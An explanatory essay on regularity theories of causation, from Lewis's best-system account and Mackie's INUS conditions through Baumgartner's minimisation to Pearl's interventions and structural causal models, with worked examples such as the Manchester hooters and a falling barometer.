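The best-system account can give different answers depending on how simplicity is weighed against strength. The gold statement loses on any sensible weighting. But critics, including Tim Maudlin and John Roberts, point out that some accidents are very informative, such as the fact that the planets of the solar system orbit in nearly the same plane. Adding this statement would make a system much stronger and only slightly less simple, yet it seems to be a result of how the solar system began and not a law. Roberts also doubts that scientists have a practice of weighing simplicity against information when they already take all the competing systems to be true. They do weigh simplicity against closeness of fit when they draw a curve through data, but their aim is to find out what is true.

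If the balance reflects human preferences, then so do the laws. Lewis called this the problem of "ratbag idealism", because people who found different things simple might live under different laws even if every event were the same. *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (2022) mentions his reply, which was to assume that nature is kind to us, meaning that one system is so far ahead of the others that any reasonable standard would select it. This may be true, but the definition of a law cannot guarantee it.

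Simplicity also depends on vocabulary. Chen illustrates this with a predicate F, which Lewis invented to apply to all and only the things in the actual world. The single axiom "everything is F" is as short as an axiom could be, and it excludes every way the world might have been except the actual one, so it would beat Maxwell's equations on both simplicity and strength. Lewis therefore allowed the axioms to mention only natural properties, those that mark real similarities between things. Having negative charge is a natural property, while the property of either having negative charge or being the Eiffel Tower is much less natural.

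Natural properties would also solve Goodman's problem about emeralds, since green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't. They would rule out Tooley's elaborate description of Smith's garden as well. But Lewis did not define naturalness in other terms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on regularity theories calls it notoriously difficult to define. The article argues that without natural properties, which patterns count as causal would depend on us, even though the patterns themselves would not. A regularity theorist must therefore accept either that human standards partly determine what causes what, or that the world contains similarities which no pattern of events explains.

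### Coincidence and necessity

Philosophers who regard laws as summaries call themselves Humeans, and their opponents object that summaries leave the order of the world unexplained. Bodies have attracted one another in the same way on countless occasions, though they could have done otherwise. If nothing made them behave alike, this uniformity looks like an astonishing coincidence.

Filomeno's *Are non-accidental regularities a cosmic coincidence?* turns this complaint into an argument about probabilities. A world that lasts for N moments and can be in one of two states at each has 2<sup>N</sup> possible histories, each of which can be written as a string of N zeros and ones. A history is orderly if a description much shorter than its string can generate it, as "repeat 01 a million times" does. Even if a description only has to be more than 20 digits shorter, fewer than one history in a million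 is orderly, because there are fewer than 2<sup>N−20</sup> such descriptions. If Humeans have no reason to think any history more probable than another, they should give them all the same probability. An orderly world is then extremely improbable and needs an explanation that Humeans do not have.

Humeans usually reject the step to equal probabilities. They hold that nothing selected this history from a range of possible ones, so no objective chance could make an orderly world unlikely. Filomeno replies that the probabilities concern what an ideally rational person should believe before knowing which world is actual. Such a person would know all the possibilities and that no chance favoured any of them, so equal confidence in each would be reasonable.

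However, someone who began by regarding all histories as equally probable could never learn from experience. Exactly half of the histories that begin with a thousand ones continue with another one, so even after seeing a thousand ones, this person would give even odds on the next digit. An opponent of Humeanism may say that this is the right result for a world without real laws, while a Humean can reply that it is a good reason not to begin with equal probabilities.

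The Australian philosopher David Armstrong held that the law that all Fs are Gs is a relation of necessitation between the properties F and G, which he wrote N(F,G). Being uranium necessitates being less than a mile across, but being gold does not. On this view, the uniform behaviour of things has an explanation, and no one has to weigh simplicity against strength.

Lewis objected that the relation cannot make anything happen merely by being called "necessitation", "any more than one can have mighty biceps just by being called 'Armstrong'". Bas van Fraassen argued that Armstrong must both say what the relation is and show why it follows from N(F,G) that every F is G. Armstrong later answered that the relation is causation, holding between types instead of tokens. Even if this answer works as an account of laws, it cannot help someone who wants to use laws to explain causation, because it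 already relies on causation.

Humeans also deny that laws must govern events in order to explain them, a position Loewer defends in *Humean Laws and Explanation*. He answers the related charge of circularity by separating two kinds of explanation. Events explain laws by making them true, while laws explain events scientifically by fitting them into a wider pattern. This distinction does not explain why there is a wider pattern at all, which was the original complaint.

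The Humeans' opponents also need an unexplained assumption. Suppose we infer a governing law from a hundred green emeralds because it would best explain why they are all green. *Do laws explain regularities?* asks why the law should not be that all emeralds are grue. To rule this out, we have to assume that the governing laws are simple in terms of the properties we find simple. Humeans can make the same assumption directly about the regularities.

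### Causation without regularity

Not all regularities are causal, and some philosophers object that causation can also occur without a regularity. A giant meteor probably caused the extinction of the dinosaurs, but dinosaur extinctions do not regularly follow giant meteor impacts, since there are no dinosaurs left for another impact to kill.

Laws give the regularity theorist a better answer here than Hume's definition does. The impact can count as a cause of the dinosaurs' extinction if general laws, with many instances elsewhere, connect it with the dust and cold that followed, and connect these with the deaths of large animals. The whole combination of impact, climate and dinosaurs need not occur twice. This also greatly weakens Russell's objection that a complete cause may occur only once.

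A deeper objection is that whether the meteor killed the dinosaurs seems to depend only on what happened on Earth at the time. On a Humean view, it depends on the laws, which in turn depend on events throughout the universe. Reid, and later the American philosopher C. J. Ducasse, denied that a particular case of causation requires a regularity. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe questioned whether causal judgements share a common element. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this line of thought, such judgements are fundamentally about kicks, pushes and the like, and contain no separate ingredient of causation. Someone who sees a girl kick a ball would then have seen a case of causation, without comparing it with other kicks.

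Kistler adds that a person can learn from a single burn that flames hurt. This is weaker evidence, because Hume allowed that people with enough general experience can learn a cause from one clear experiment. How someone learns of a cause also does not settle what causation is. A regularity theorist can say that the girl's kick moved the ball because of laws the onlooker does not need to know. Opponents will reply that no event in a distant galaxy could make the kick any less of a cause, and the theorist has to give up that intuition.

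Causes that only sometimes produce their effects are a more serious problem. Kistler's example is the drug benfluorex, which causes fatal heart failure in a significant proportion of patients but not all. Mill would have looked for the missing conditions. When one person dies after eating a dish that others survive, he says, the real cause is the dish together with that person's constitution and state of health. The same may be true of benfluorex. But according to current physics, no further condition determines when an atom of radioactive carbon will decay, and the laws give only a probability.

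*Humean Supervenience in the Light of Contemporary Science* (2009) explains that Lewis extended the best-system account to probabilistic laws by adding a third virtue, fit, to simplicity and strength. One system fits better than another if it gives a higher probability to the actual course of events. The best system may then include laws that leave individual events open. If causes can work through such laws, an effect need not always follow its cause. The cause may only make the effect more probable, perhaps raising its chance from zero to one in a thousand. But a falling barometer also makes a storm more probable, in the sense that storms are more frequent after it falls than at other times.

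## Joint effects of a common cause and Mackie's account

The falling barometer is a harder case for a regularity theory than night and day, because laws of nature underlie the regularity. A drop in atmospheric pressure (C) first makes the mercury fall (A) and later brings a storm (B). Suppose for simplicity that the mercury never falls unless the pressure drops, and that a storm follows every drop. Then a storm follows every fall of the mercury, and the fall meets all three of Hume's conditions for a cause.

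Requiring the pattern to be lawful does not rule out the mercury's fall as a cause of the storm. If the laws imply that the mercury falls only when the pressure drops, and that a storm follows every drop in pressure, they also imply that a storm follows every fall of the mercury. On the best-system account, that generalisation is also a law.

Mill might answer that the sequence is conditional, since no storm would follow if someone drew the mercury down by hand. But we can add "and nobody is tampering with the barometer" to the description of the supposed cause. A storm then follows whenever the description is true, and the description still includes the fall of the mercury.

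The order of events in time does not help either. It rules out the storm as a cause of the fall, but not the fall as a cause of the storm, because the fall comes first. Time order also settles the direction of causation only by stipulation. "Whenever A occurs, B occurs" is logically equivalent to "whenever B is absent, A is absent", so nothing in the pattern itself marks A as the cause. A theorist who adds that the earlier event is always the cause rules out by definition any cause that occurs at the same time as its effect or after it. The theorist also can't then explain the direction of time in terms of causation, as Reichenbach and others hoped to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on regularity theories does not regard these problems as decisive, because no rival theory has fully explained the direction of causation.

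The same article says that the problem of joint effects contributed significantly to the decline of regularity theories, and it dates the decline from a 1973 paper by David Lewis. Lewis stated a version of the theory in order to reject it. Roughly, *c* causes *e* if both occur and if the laws and some particular facts imply that *e* occurs when we add that *c* does, but not otherwise. The barometer meets this condition because the laws and the fall of the mercury together imply that there will be a storm today, while the laws alone do not. Lewis's version also counts some effects as causes of their own causes, and it counts pre-empted would-be causes as real ones. He admitted he could not prove that the theory was beyond repair, but he thought its prospects poor. He proposed starting instead from Hume's counterfactual formula, and many philosophers followed him.

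### Causes as parts of sufficient conditions

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie published the most developed regularity theory of the time in 1965 and expanded it in a 1974 book. He began from the fact that ordinary causes rarely satisfy Hume's definition. For example, a short circuit may start a fire that burns down a house, but most short circuits do not burn houses down, and many houses burn down without one.

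Mackie's answer was that the short circuit belongs to a cluster of conditions. The cluster might consist of the short circuit, the presence of oxygen and the absence of a sprinkler system. Other clusters can also burn down a house, such as an arsonist with petrol and oxygen, or a burning tree that falls on the roof. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition of the fire, meaning an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition:

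- **Insufficient:** a short circuit alone does not burn a house down.
- **Non-redundant:** the rest of its cluster, oxygen and no sprinklers, does not burn a house down without it.
- **Unnecessary:** the house could have burned down through another cluster.
- **Sufficient:** a fire follows whenever the whole cluster is present.

A formula makes the structure easier to see. Write ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and ↔ for "if and only if". A simple case has the form

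(C<sub>1</sub> ∧ C<sub>2</sub>) ∨ D<sub>1</sub> ↔ E

Here E is the fire, C<sub>1</sub> the short circuit, C<sub>2</sub> everything else in its cluster, and D<sub>1</sub> the falling tree. The formula expresses only a regularity, that fires occur exactly when the first cluster or the tree is present. On Mackie's theory, C<sub>1</sub> caused a particular fire if C<sub>1</sub> is at least an INUS condition of E and every member of its cluster was present on that occasion. He wrote "at least" to allow for simpler cases, such as a cause that is sufficient by itself.

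This definition handles Russell's difficulty about assassins. A shot at the president is not always followed by a death, but it can be a non-redundant part of a cluster that is. The part must be non-redundant because we can add anything to a sufficient condition without making it less sufficient. Baumgartner's *Regularity Theories Reassessed* points out that if a match lights whenever someone strikes it while it is dry and oxygen is present, it also lights whenever someone does all this and sings a song. We can delete the song and the rest remains sufficient, so the song is not a cause. C. D. Broad proposed this test in 1930. It uses only logic and the record of what happens, so a regularity theorist can accept it.

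Mackie also held that people look for causes against a fixed background, which he called the causal field. Someone who asks why a man died usually takes for granted that the man was born and lived until then. His birth is therefore part of the field and not a candidate cause, although someone who chose a wider field could count it as one.

The formula supports inferences in two directions. If the short circuit's cluster is present, we can infer a fire. If there was a fire and no tree fell, we can infer that the short circuit's cluster was present. Investigators often reason backwards like this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the theory's ability to explain how as a merit. But backward inference also makes the barometer qualify as a cause again.

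### The Manchester hooters

Mackie found the counterexample himself, by adapting a case from Russell. At five o'clock the hooters of Manchester's factories sound, and a moment later workers in London stop work and go home. Nobody in London can hear the Manchester hooters. Let the letters stand for the following:

- C: it is five o'clock, the end of the working day.
- A: the Manchester hooters sound.
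- B: the London workers leave.
- X and Y: whatever else has to be in place for five o'clock to set off the hooters in Manchester (X) and to send the workers home in London (Y).
- D: anything else that sets off the Manchester hooters.
- E: anything else that makes the London workers leave.

The regularities are then

(C ∧ X) ∨ D ↔ A

(C ∧ Y) ∨ E ↔ B

Five o'clock is an INUS condition of both A and B, as it should be. The cluster A ∧ ¬D ∧ Y consists of the hooters sounding in Manchester, the absence of any unusual trigger for them, and the usual arrangements in London.

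1. The hooters sound only if C ∧ X or D is present.
2. D is absent, so C ∧ X is present, and therefore it is five o'clock.
3. Y is present too, so C ∧ Y is present.
4. C ∧ Y is sufficient for B, so the London workers leave.

The cluster is therefore sufficient for the workers' departure, and none of its members is redundant. Without A, the rest of the cluster is also present at three in the afternoon, when everyone is working. Without ¬D, an engineer might be testing the hooters at three o'clock. Without Y, it might be five o'clock on a day when the London arrangements have broken down. The cluster isn't necessary, because a fire drill would also bring the workers out. The sounding of the Manchester hooters is therefore an INUS condition of the departure in London. Since the other members of the cluster are also present on an ordinary day, Mackie's theory counts the sounding as a cause of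 the departure.

Mackie wrote that the London departure "unconditionally" follows this conjunction of features, so Mill's requirement does not exclude it either. The barometer case has the same structure. The fall of the mercury, the absence of tampering and whatever else must be present for a drop in pressure to bring a storm are together sufficient for the storm, and the fall of the mercury is a non-redundant part of that cluster. The derivation depends on step 2, which reasons from an effect back to its cause. Nothing in the theory rules out that step, since "if and only if" holds in both directions.

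### Mackie's appeal to causal priority

Mackie concluded that his theory was at best incomplete and that a cause must also be causally prior to its effect. As a first approximation, he said that *c* was prior to *e* if an agent could in principle have prevented *e* by preventing *c*. People in London would have stayed at work if the London hooters had been silenced, but not if only the Manchester ones had been.

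This gives the right answer about the hooters, but "preventing" is itself a causal word. Baumgartner objects that notions like agency and manipulation seem to presuppose an understanding of causation, so they cannot help to define it. He adds that volcanic eruptions on Saturn have causes and effects although no human can manipulate them. Mackie meant the agent only as an aid, and his final version leaves agents out. On that version, *c* is prior to *e* if there was a time at which *c* was already fixed and *e* was not.

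The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Mackie did not think this analysis succeeded. One difficulty is that his regularities have no exceptions. If everything follows from earlier conditions in this way, it was fixed long before five o'clock both that the hooters would sound and that the workers would leave, and there was never a time when only one of these was fixed.

### Removing superfluous alternatives

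In 2001 Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May proposed a repair that uses neither agents nor time, which Michael Baumgartner has since developed. Graßhoff and May noticed that Mackie had removed superfluous members from each cluster but not superfluous clusters from the list of alternatives. For example, if every fire involves a short circuit, an arsonist or a falling tree, then every fire also involves a short circuit, an arsonist, a falling tree or a full moon. Mackie's theory excludes the full moon because it is not sufficient for a fire, but it cannot exclude A ∧ ¬D in this way, because that cluster is sufficient for B.

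Graßhoff and May therefore required the list to be minimally necessary. Together, the clusters must cover every occurrence of the effect, and deleting any one of them must leave some occurrence uncovered.

In the hooters example, suppose X and Y always hold, so we can leave them out. Let D be a test of the Manchester hooters and E a fire drill in London. The regularities become A ↔ C ∨ D and B ↔ C ∨ E. Five o'clock, a hooter test and a fire drill can each be present or absent, which makes eight combinations.

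| Row | C: five o'clock | D: hooter test | E: fire drill | A: hooters sound | B: Londoners leave | A ∧ ¬D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
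| 8 | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The cluster A ∧ ¬D is present in rows 3 and 4, and the Londoners leave in both, so it is sufficient for B. Neither half is sufficient alone, since the hooters sound in row 6 and there is no hooter test in row 8, and the Londoners stay at work both times. Mackie's theory therefore accepts the following regularity, which is true in all eight rows:

(A ∧ ¬D) ∨ C ∨ E ↔ B

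The Londoners leave in rows 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7. Now delete the alternatives one at a time:

- Without E, nothing covers rows 5 and 7, in which a fire drill brings the workers out before five.
- Without C, nothing covers row 2, in which it is five o'clock, a hooter test is under way and there is no drill.
- Without A ∧ ¬D, the other two still cover all six rows.

Only A ∧ ¬D is superfluous. Removing it leaves C ∨ E ↔ B, which includes only the two real causes, not the Manchester hooters.

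The requirement also excludes some of the coincidences that caused problems for Hume's definition. Baumgartner, in *A Regularity Theoretic Approach to Actual Causation*, imagines that Harold Bride, the junior wireless operator on the *Titanic*, lit the only cigar of his life moments before the ship hit the iceberg. In that case, a shipwreck follows every time Bride lights a cigar. But a complete list of what precedes shipwrecks has to include collisions with icebergs, because other ships have sunk that way. That entry already covers the *Titanic*, so the list doesn't need the cigar.

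Alternative causes also let the theory distinguish cause from effect. Five o'clock guarantees that the Londoners leave, but a fire drill could also make them leave, so their leaving guarantees only that one of several causes was present. This asymmetry comes from the pattern itself, so it does not have to be stipulated. But it requires causes that always produce their effects, so the theory does not cover radioactive decay or other processes governed only by probabilities.

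### When a combination never occurs

The argument for keeping C and deleting A ∧ ¬D depends entirely on row 2. Without that row, seven remain, and the Londoners leave in rows 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. C ∨ E covers exactly those rows. So does (A ∧ ¬D) ∨ E, since E is present in rows 1, 3, 5 and 7, and A ∧ ¬D in rows 3 and 4. Neither disjunction contains anything superfluous, and both fit the record equally well, even though the first includes five o'clock as a cause and the second includes the Manchester hooters instead.

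This could easily happen, because an engineer has no reason to test the hooters at five o'clock, when they are about to sound anyway. If tests never take place at five, rows 1 and 2 disappear, and A ∧ ¬D is present exactly when it is five o'clock.

A missing row can also hide a missing factor. Suppose investigators record everything in the table except the time of day. Rows 2 and 6 then look alike, because in both the hooters sounded, a test was under way and there was no fire drill. Yet the Londoners left in one case and stayed in the other. By Hume's sixth rule, something must have differed, so the investigators look for another factor. Once they find C and add it to the table, A ∧ ¬D becomes superfluous. If row 2 never occurs, no two cases conflict, so the investigators have no reason to look for another factor.

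Baumgartner therefore adds a second requirement, permanence. A factor is a cause only if it remains in the minimised list however many more suitable factors we consider. The Manchester hooters might remain in the list for a small table but drop out for a larger one. Suppose the hooters break down one day and the Londoners still leave at five. On that day A ∧ ¬D is absent and there is no drill, so the list (A ∧ ¬D) ∨ E fails, while C ∨ E still holds.

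May pointed to a warning sign that investigators can look for before the table is complete. Clusters that reach an effect by way of a common cause contain factors that are never both absent, as with A and ¬D, since a hooter test always makes the hooters sound. The sign is fallible, though, because one factor can produce another and also block the second factor's effect.

The repair therefore works only if the factors vary independently enough for the informative combinations to occur. This becomes harder as factors are added, because three factors that can each be present or absent have eight combinations, ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. Instead of waiting for the hooters to break down, an investigator can silence them at five o'clock. Intervening in this way is the usual method of making factors vary independently.

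For a regularity theorist, the missing row is more than a practical problem. If investigators merely failed to see the combination, the full history of the world still rules out the hooters as a cause. If the combination never occurs, and no other event rules out the hooters, then no fact about what actually happens favours five o'clock over the hooters. The theorist can't say that the Londoners would have left if a test had taken place at five, because the theory was supposed to explain causation without such claims.

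Baumgartner accepts this consequence for very simple worlds. In a universe where C causes both A and B and nothing else ever happens, the three always occur together, so the table has only two rows, and no minimisation can separate cause from effect or one effect from another. He replies that our world is far more complex, and that every effect in it has at least two alternative causes. He also doubts that the simple universe would contain any determinate causal facts. Andreas and Günther (2024), in *A Regularity Theory of Causation*, agree that his assumption about our world seems accurate. But they think a good theory should give the right answer in any conceivable case, including one in which an event has only one cause.

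### Further repairs

Minimising the list of causes for each effect separately was not enough. Baumgartner and Falk's *Boolean Difference-Making* (2023) describes a city with a wind farm and a nuclear plant. The city has power if the wind farm is in service and the wind is blowing, or if the nuclear plant is running. An alarm sounds if either plant is out of service. These two regularities imply a third, that the nuclear plant is running if and only if either the city has power while the wind farm is out of service or the alarm is silent. Nothing in this list of alternatives is superfluous, so on the earlier theory, a silent alarm is a cause of the nuclear plant's running.

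Baumgartner and Falk generated causal structures at random and found regularities of this kind in about 35 per cent of them. They solve the problem by applying the test for superfluous elements to the whole set of regularities at once. The statement about the nuclear plant follows from the statements about the power supply and the alarm, so we can delete it without losing any information. We can't delete either of the other two, because the remaining pair does not imply it. We therefore can't settle what causes what by studying one effect at a time.

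Some patterns still fit more than one causal structure. Suppose a warning light comes on whenever a boiler's valve sticks or its pipe is blocked, and at no other time. The boiler bursts whenever the valve sticks, the pipe is blocked or lightning strikes. The fault might turn on the light and burst the boiler by separate routes. Or the events might form a chain, in which the fault turns on the light and the light's circuit overheats the boiler. Both structures produce the same record. Baumgartner and Falk report that every chain of deterministic causes has a common-cause counterpart of this kind. To tell the two apart, investigators have to bring in another factor, such as a short circuit that turns on the light when there is no fault, and see whether the boiler bursts.

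Baumgartner and Falk assume that further factors will always resolve such ambiguities if there is a real conflict about the causes, because the complete pattern of events in our world corresponds to exactly one causal structure. This is a background assumption that they do not argue for from the regularities. They also assume that the factors in the table stand for natural properties, so they get no further than Lewis on the problem of choosing the right event types. In practice, nobody has the complete pattern. On their view, a causal conclusion gains support the longer it survives as investigators add factors.

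### The dilemma about reduction

Andreas and Günther's 2024 theory builds on Baumgartner's minimised regularities but allows only forward inferences, from causes to effects. In the hooters case, we reasoned backwards from the hooters to the time of day, and then forwards to the workers' departure. To find out what follows from A, Andreas and Günther take A as given and delete the regularity that states when A occurs. Once "the hooters sound if and only if it is five o'clock or there is a test" is deleted, we cannot infer from the hooters that it is five o'clock, so the departure no longer follows. Unlike an intervention, this procedure does not suppose that anything happened differently from how it did.

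The procedure requires knowing which side of each regularity is the effect. Andreas and Günther hoped to infer this from the pattern of events, as Baumgartner does. But in another paper of the same year, they raised a dilemma for his theory that also applies to theirs. Such a theory can either reduce causation to regularities or be applied to the standard cases in the literature, but not both. The January 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article lists this dilemma among the latest developments.

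The dilemma arises because the theory needs two assumptions that can conflict. To find the direction of causation, it assumes that every effect has at least two alternative causes, and that we can add the second to the table if it is missing. To decide what caused a particular event, it assumes that the description of the case is already complete. Otherwise, when two shots each seem to have killed a man, one might turn out to have been pre-empted by another shot. But many standard cases contain an effect with only one cause, such as a lamp that lights if and only if someone presses its switch. If the description is complete, we cannot add a second cause, and nothing in the pattern shows whether the switch lights the lamp or the lamp moves the switch.

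Andreas and Günther responded with a non-reductive version, which takes the direction of each law-like statement as given and then uses forward inference to decide which events are causes. They remain optimistic that someone will find a reductive theory that can handle effects with a single cause, perhaps by treating the standard cases as simplified descriptions of richer ones. Their non-reductive version gives the right result for the Manchester hooters, but using it requires already knowing that five o'clock sets off the hooters and not the reverse.

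## The difference between observing and intervening

If someone silenced the Manchester hooters at five o'clock, the London workers would still go home, which would show that the hooters do not cause them to leave. This test works because a person, rather than the clock, decides whether the hooters sound. Observing that something is in a state can support quite different predictions from putting it into that state, as the barometer example shows.

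### The barometer in numbers

Suppose that a weather front, with its low pressure, is present on 30 per cent of days. The barometer reads low on 95 per cent of days with a front and on 5 per cent of other days. A storm follows on 80 per cent of days with a front and on 10 per cent of other days, whatever the barometer reads. Over 10,000 typical days, the counts are:

| | Days | Days with a low reading | Storms after a low reading | All storms |
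|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 3,000 | 2,850 | 2,280 | 2,400 |
| No front | 7,000 | 350 | 35 | 700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,200 | 2,315 | 3,100 |

Storms follow 2,315 of the 3,200 low readings, so the probability of a storm given a low reading, written P(storm | low), is about 0.72. If someone jams the barometer so that it reads low every day, fronts come and go as before, and storms follow on 3,100 of the 10,000 days. The probability of a storm when someone makes the barometer read low, written P(storm | do(low)), is 0.31. Jamming the barometer high also gives 0.31, although storms follow only about 12 per cent of high readings on an untouched barometer.

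Both probabilities are averages of the storm rates with and without a front:

P(storm | low) = 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.11 ≈ 0.72

P(storm | do(low)) = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.31

The two differ only in the probability of a front. When the weather produces a low reading, the probability of a front rises from 0.30 to 0.89. When someone sets the reading by hand, it is no evidence of a front, so the probability stays at 0.30.

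A sailor deciding whether to leave harbour needs the first number, while someone who hopes to prevent storms by keeping the barometer's reading high needs the second. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, makes the same point about smoking. If a gene caused both smoking and cancer, and smoking did no harm, smoking would still be a good predictor of cancer, but that would not be a reason to give up cigarettes.

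### Structural causal models

To calculate the second number, we had to know which parts of the system would stay the same when someone jammed the barometer. A structural causal model contains this information. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four parts:

1. Background variables, whose values come from outside the model.
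2. The variables that the model is meant to explain.
3. A function for each explained variable, which computes its value from background variables and other explained variables.
4. A probability distribution over the background variables.

In the barometer case, let F, B and S equal 1 when there is a front, a low reading and a storm, and 0 otherwise. The functions are:

- F ← U<sub>F</sub>
- B ← F if U<sub>B</sub> = 1, and 1 − F if U<sub>B</sub> = 0
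- S ← 1 if U<sub>S</sub> is below 0.8 (with a front) or below 0.1 (without one), and 0 otherwise

The background variable U<sub>F</sub> equals 1 with probability 0.3. U<sub>B</sub> equals 1 when the barometer reads correctly, which has probability 0.95, and U<sub>S</sub> is a random number between 0 and 1. The three are independent. The arrow means "takes the value of" and runs one way only, whereas an ordinary equation can be solved in either direction.

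The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-notation for changes to such a model. The operation do(B = 1) replaces the function for B with B ← 1 and leaves everything else alone. The front no longer affects the reading, but it still affects the storm. In the altered model, the probability of a storm is 0.31.

### What counts as an intervention

Pearl's operation is a change to a set of equations. The American philosopher James Woodward has described what a change in the world must be like to correspond to it. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether X affects Y and uses some manipulation I to change X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

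1. I is the only cause of X, so X's usual causes no longer influence it.
2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X is a cause of I.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except for any that lie between X and Y.

An ordinary deliberate action may fail these conditions. If an experimenter checks the air pressure each morning and jams the barometer low whenever the pressure has dropped, storms will still follow low readings. The experimenter acts freely, but the pressure influences the choice, which breaks the third condition. A doctor who gives patients a useless drug breaks the second condition if being treated raises their spirits and so speeds their recovery. Papineau's example is a parent choosing an expensive school. Household wealth influences the choice and also improves examination results in other ways, so comparing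 results at cheap and expensive schools exaggerates the school's effect.

Randomised experiments are meant to avoid such links. If a coin toss decides whether the barometer reads high or low, the reading has no connection with fronts, so any remaining correlation with storms must come from the reading. But randomising does not guarantee the other conditions. Papineau points out that being assigned a drug at random might make people anxious enough to disrupt a mechanism that works normally in everyone else.

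An intervention does not have to involve people. A lightning strike that damages the barometer would qualify if it met the four conditions. Scientists call such events natural experiments.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels, according to what someone would have to know to answer them.

| Level | Question | Barometer example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does observing X indicate about Y? | How likely is a storm when the barometer reads low? |
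| Intervention | What would happen to Y if someone set X? | How likely is a storm if someone makes the barometer read low? |
| Counterfactual | Given what happened, would Y have been different if X had been? | The barometer read low yesterday and a storm came. Would it have come if someone had held the reading high? |

In the model, yesterday's storm would still have come, because neither the front nor U<sub>S</sub> depends on the reading.

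Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary drug whose effect looks different at each level. Of the patients who take it, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who do not. But doctors usually give it to patients with hypertension, and in this population only people with a natural resistance to the disease have hypertension. Resistant patients always survive on the drug and often survive without it, while patients without resistance always die on it. If everyone took the drug, 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did, so it is harmful as a general policy even though it looks beneficial in the records.

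The third level concerns the particular patients who went untreated. The drug would have saved only about 2 per cent of those who died, and would have killed nearly 90 per cent of those who survived. So the doctors were choosing well which patients to treat. No trial can measure these percentages directly, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't.

A network is easier to study in this respect, because an investigator can run it twice on the same input and change one activation the second time. Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to a language model that refuses harmful requests. Replacing the activations at one layer and measuring how often the model refuses provides second-level evidence. This evidence supports the claim that changing the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested, but not that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect extends to new ways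 of tricking the model. A third-level question would be which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that tricked it.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that if we drew a model at random, using any smooth probability distribution over the possible models, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. Exceptions do still exist. For example, if a fair coin sets X and Y always copies X, the results of observations and interventions together settle every counterfactual.

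The exceptions all concern the step from interventions to counterfactuals, not the step from observations to interventions. For every model, there is another that gives every observation the same probability but gives different results under some intervention.

In the barometer case, suppose we record fronts, readings and storms forever. The records fit the model above, but they also fit a model in which one hidden factor sets all three separately, in combinations that occur with the observed frequencies. In the second model, removing the front would not affect the storm. No amount of recording would distinguish the two models, because they give exactly the same probabilities for every combination of front, reading and storm.

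The theorem still allows causal conclusions from observations, but they need support from something else, such as an assumption about which variables can influence which. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this is "no causes in, no causes out".

### A two-unit network

A very small network can satisfy all of Hume's conditions and still mislead an observer. It has one input x, which is 0 or 1, two units a and b, and an output y:

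- a = x
- b = x
- y = 0·a + 1·b

Both units feed directly into the output, so they are contiguous with it, and both take their values before the output does. On every input, y is 1 if and only if a is 1, and the same is true of b. The regularity definition therefore counts each unit's activity as a cause of the output. Changing the units one at a time gives a different result.

| Run | x | a | b | y |
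|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undisturbed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(a = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| do(b = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only b makes a difference. The network multiplies a by zero, so nothing that happens to a can reach the output.

Since a and b copy the same input, the wiring rules out any run in which one is 1 and the other is 0, whereas the informative combination in the story of the hooters only happened to be missing. An investigator who recorded every possible run still couldn't tell a and b apart. Baumgartner's minimisation doesn't help either, because the full record has only two rows.

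The zero weight is easy to see in a network this small. In a large one, reading a single weight rarely shows whether a component causes an output, so investigators change components directly, by ablation or activation patching.

### Causes from correlations

Experiments are often impossible, and epidemiologists and economists regularly draw causal conclusions from records alone. They rely on the way some correlations disappear when a third factor is held constant. W screens off X from Y if X and Y are correlated overall but independent once we know W:

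P(X and Y | W) = P(X | W) × P(Y | W)

Fronts screen off low readings from storms in this sense, just as tainted food screened off the two actors' illnesses from each other.

Reichenbach proposed the principle that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that screens them off from each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required the two events to be independent both when the common cause is present and when it is absent, and each to be more probable when it is present. Together these conditions imply that the two events are correlated, so the common cause explains the correlation.

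Papineau describes three assumptions that investigators use to infer causes from correlations. The first, which extends Reichenbach's principle, is that if two quantities are correlated, one causes the other or they share a cause. The second, known as faithfulness, is that uncorrelated quantities are not causally linked in either of these ways. The third is that the record includes every common cause of the quantities in it. It need not include all their causes, which would be hopeless to attempt.

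Suppose a survey finds that anxiety and body weight are uncorrelated, but that each is correlated with high blood pressure. By the first assumption, blood pressure has a causal link with both. If blood pressure caused both, or if weight affected blood pressure and blood pressure affected anxiety, weight and anxiety would be correlated too. The remaining possibility is that weight and anxiety each raise blood pressure. This inference doesn't require changing anyone's weight. But if social class affects both anxiety and blood pressure, and the survey omits it, the conclusion about anxiety may be false.

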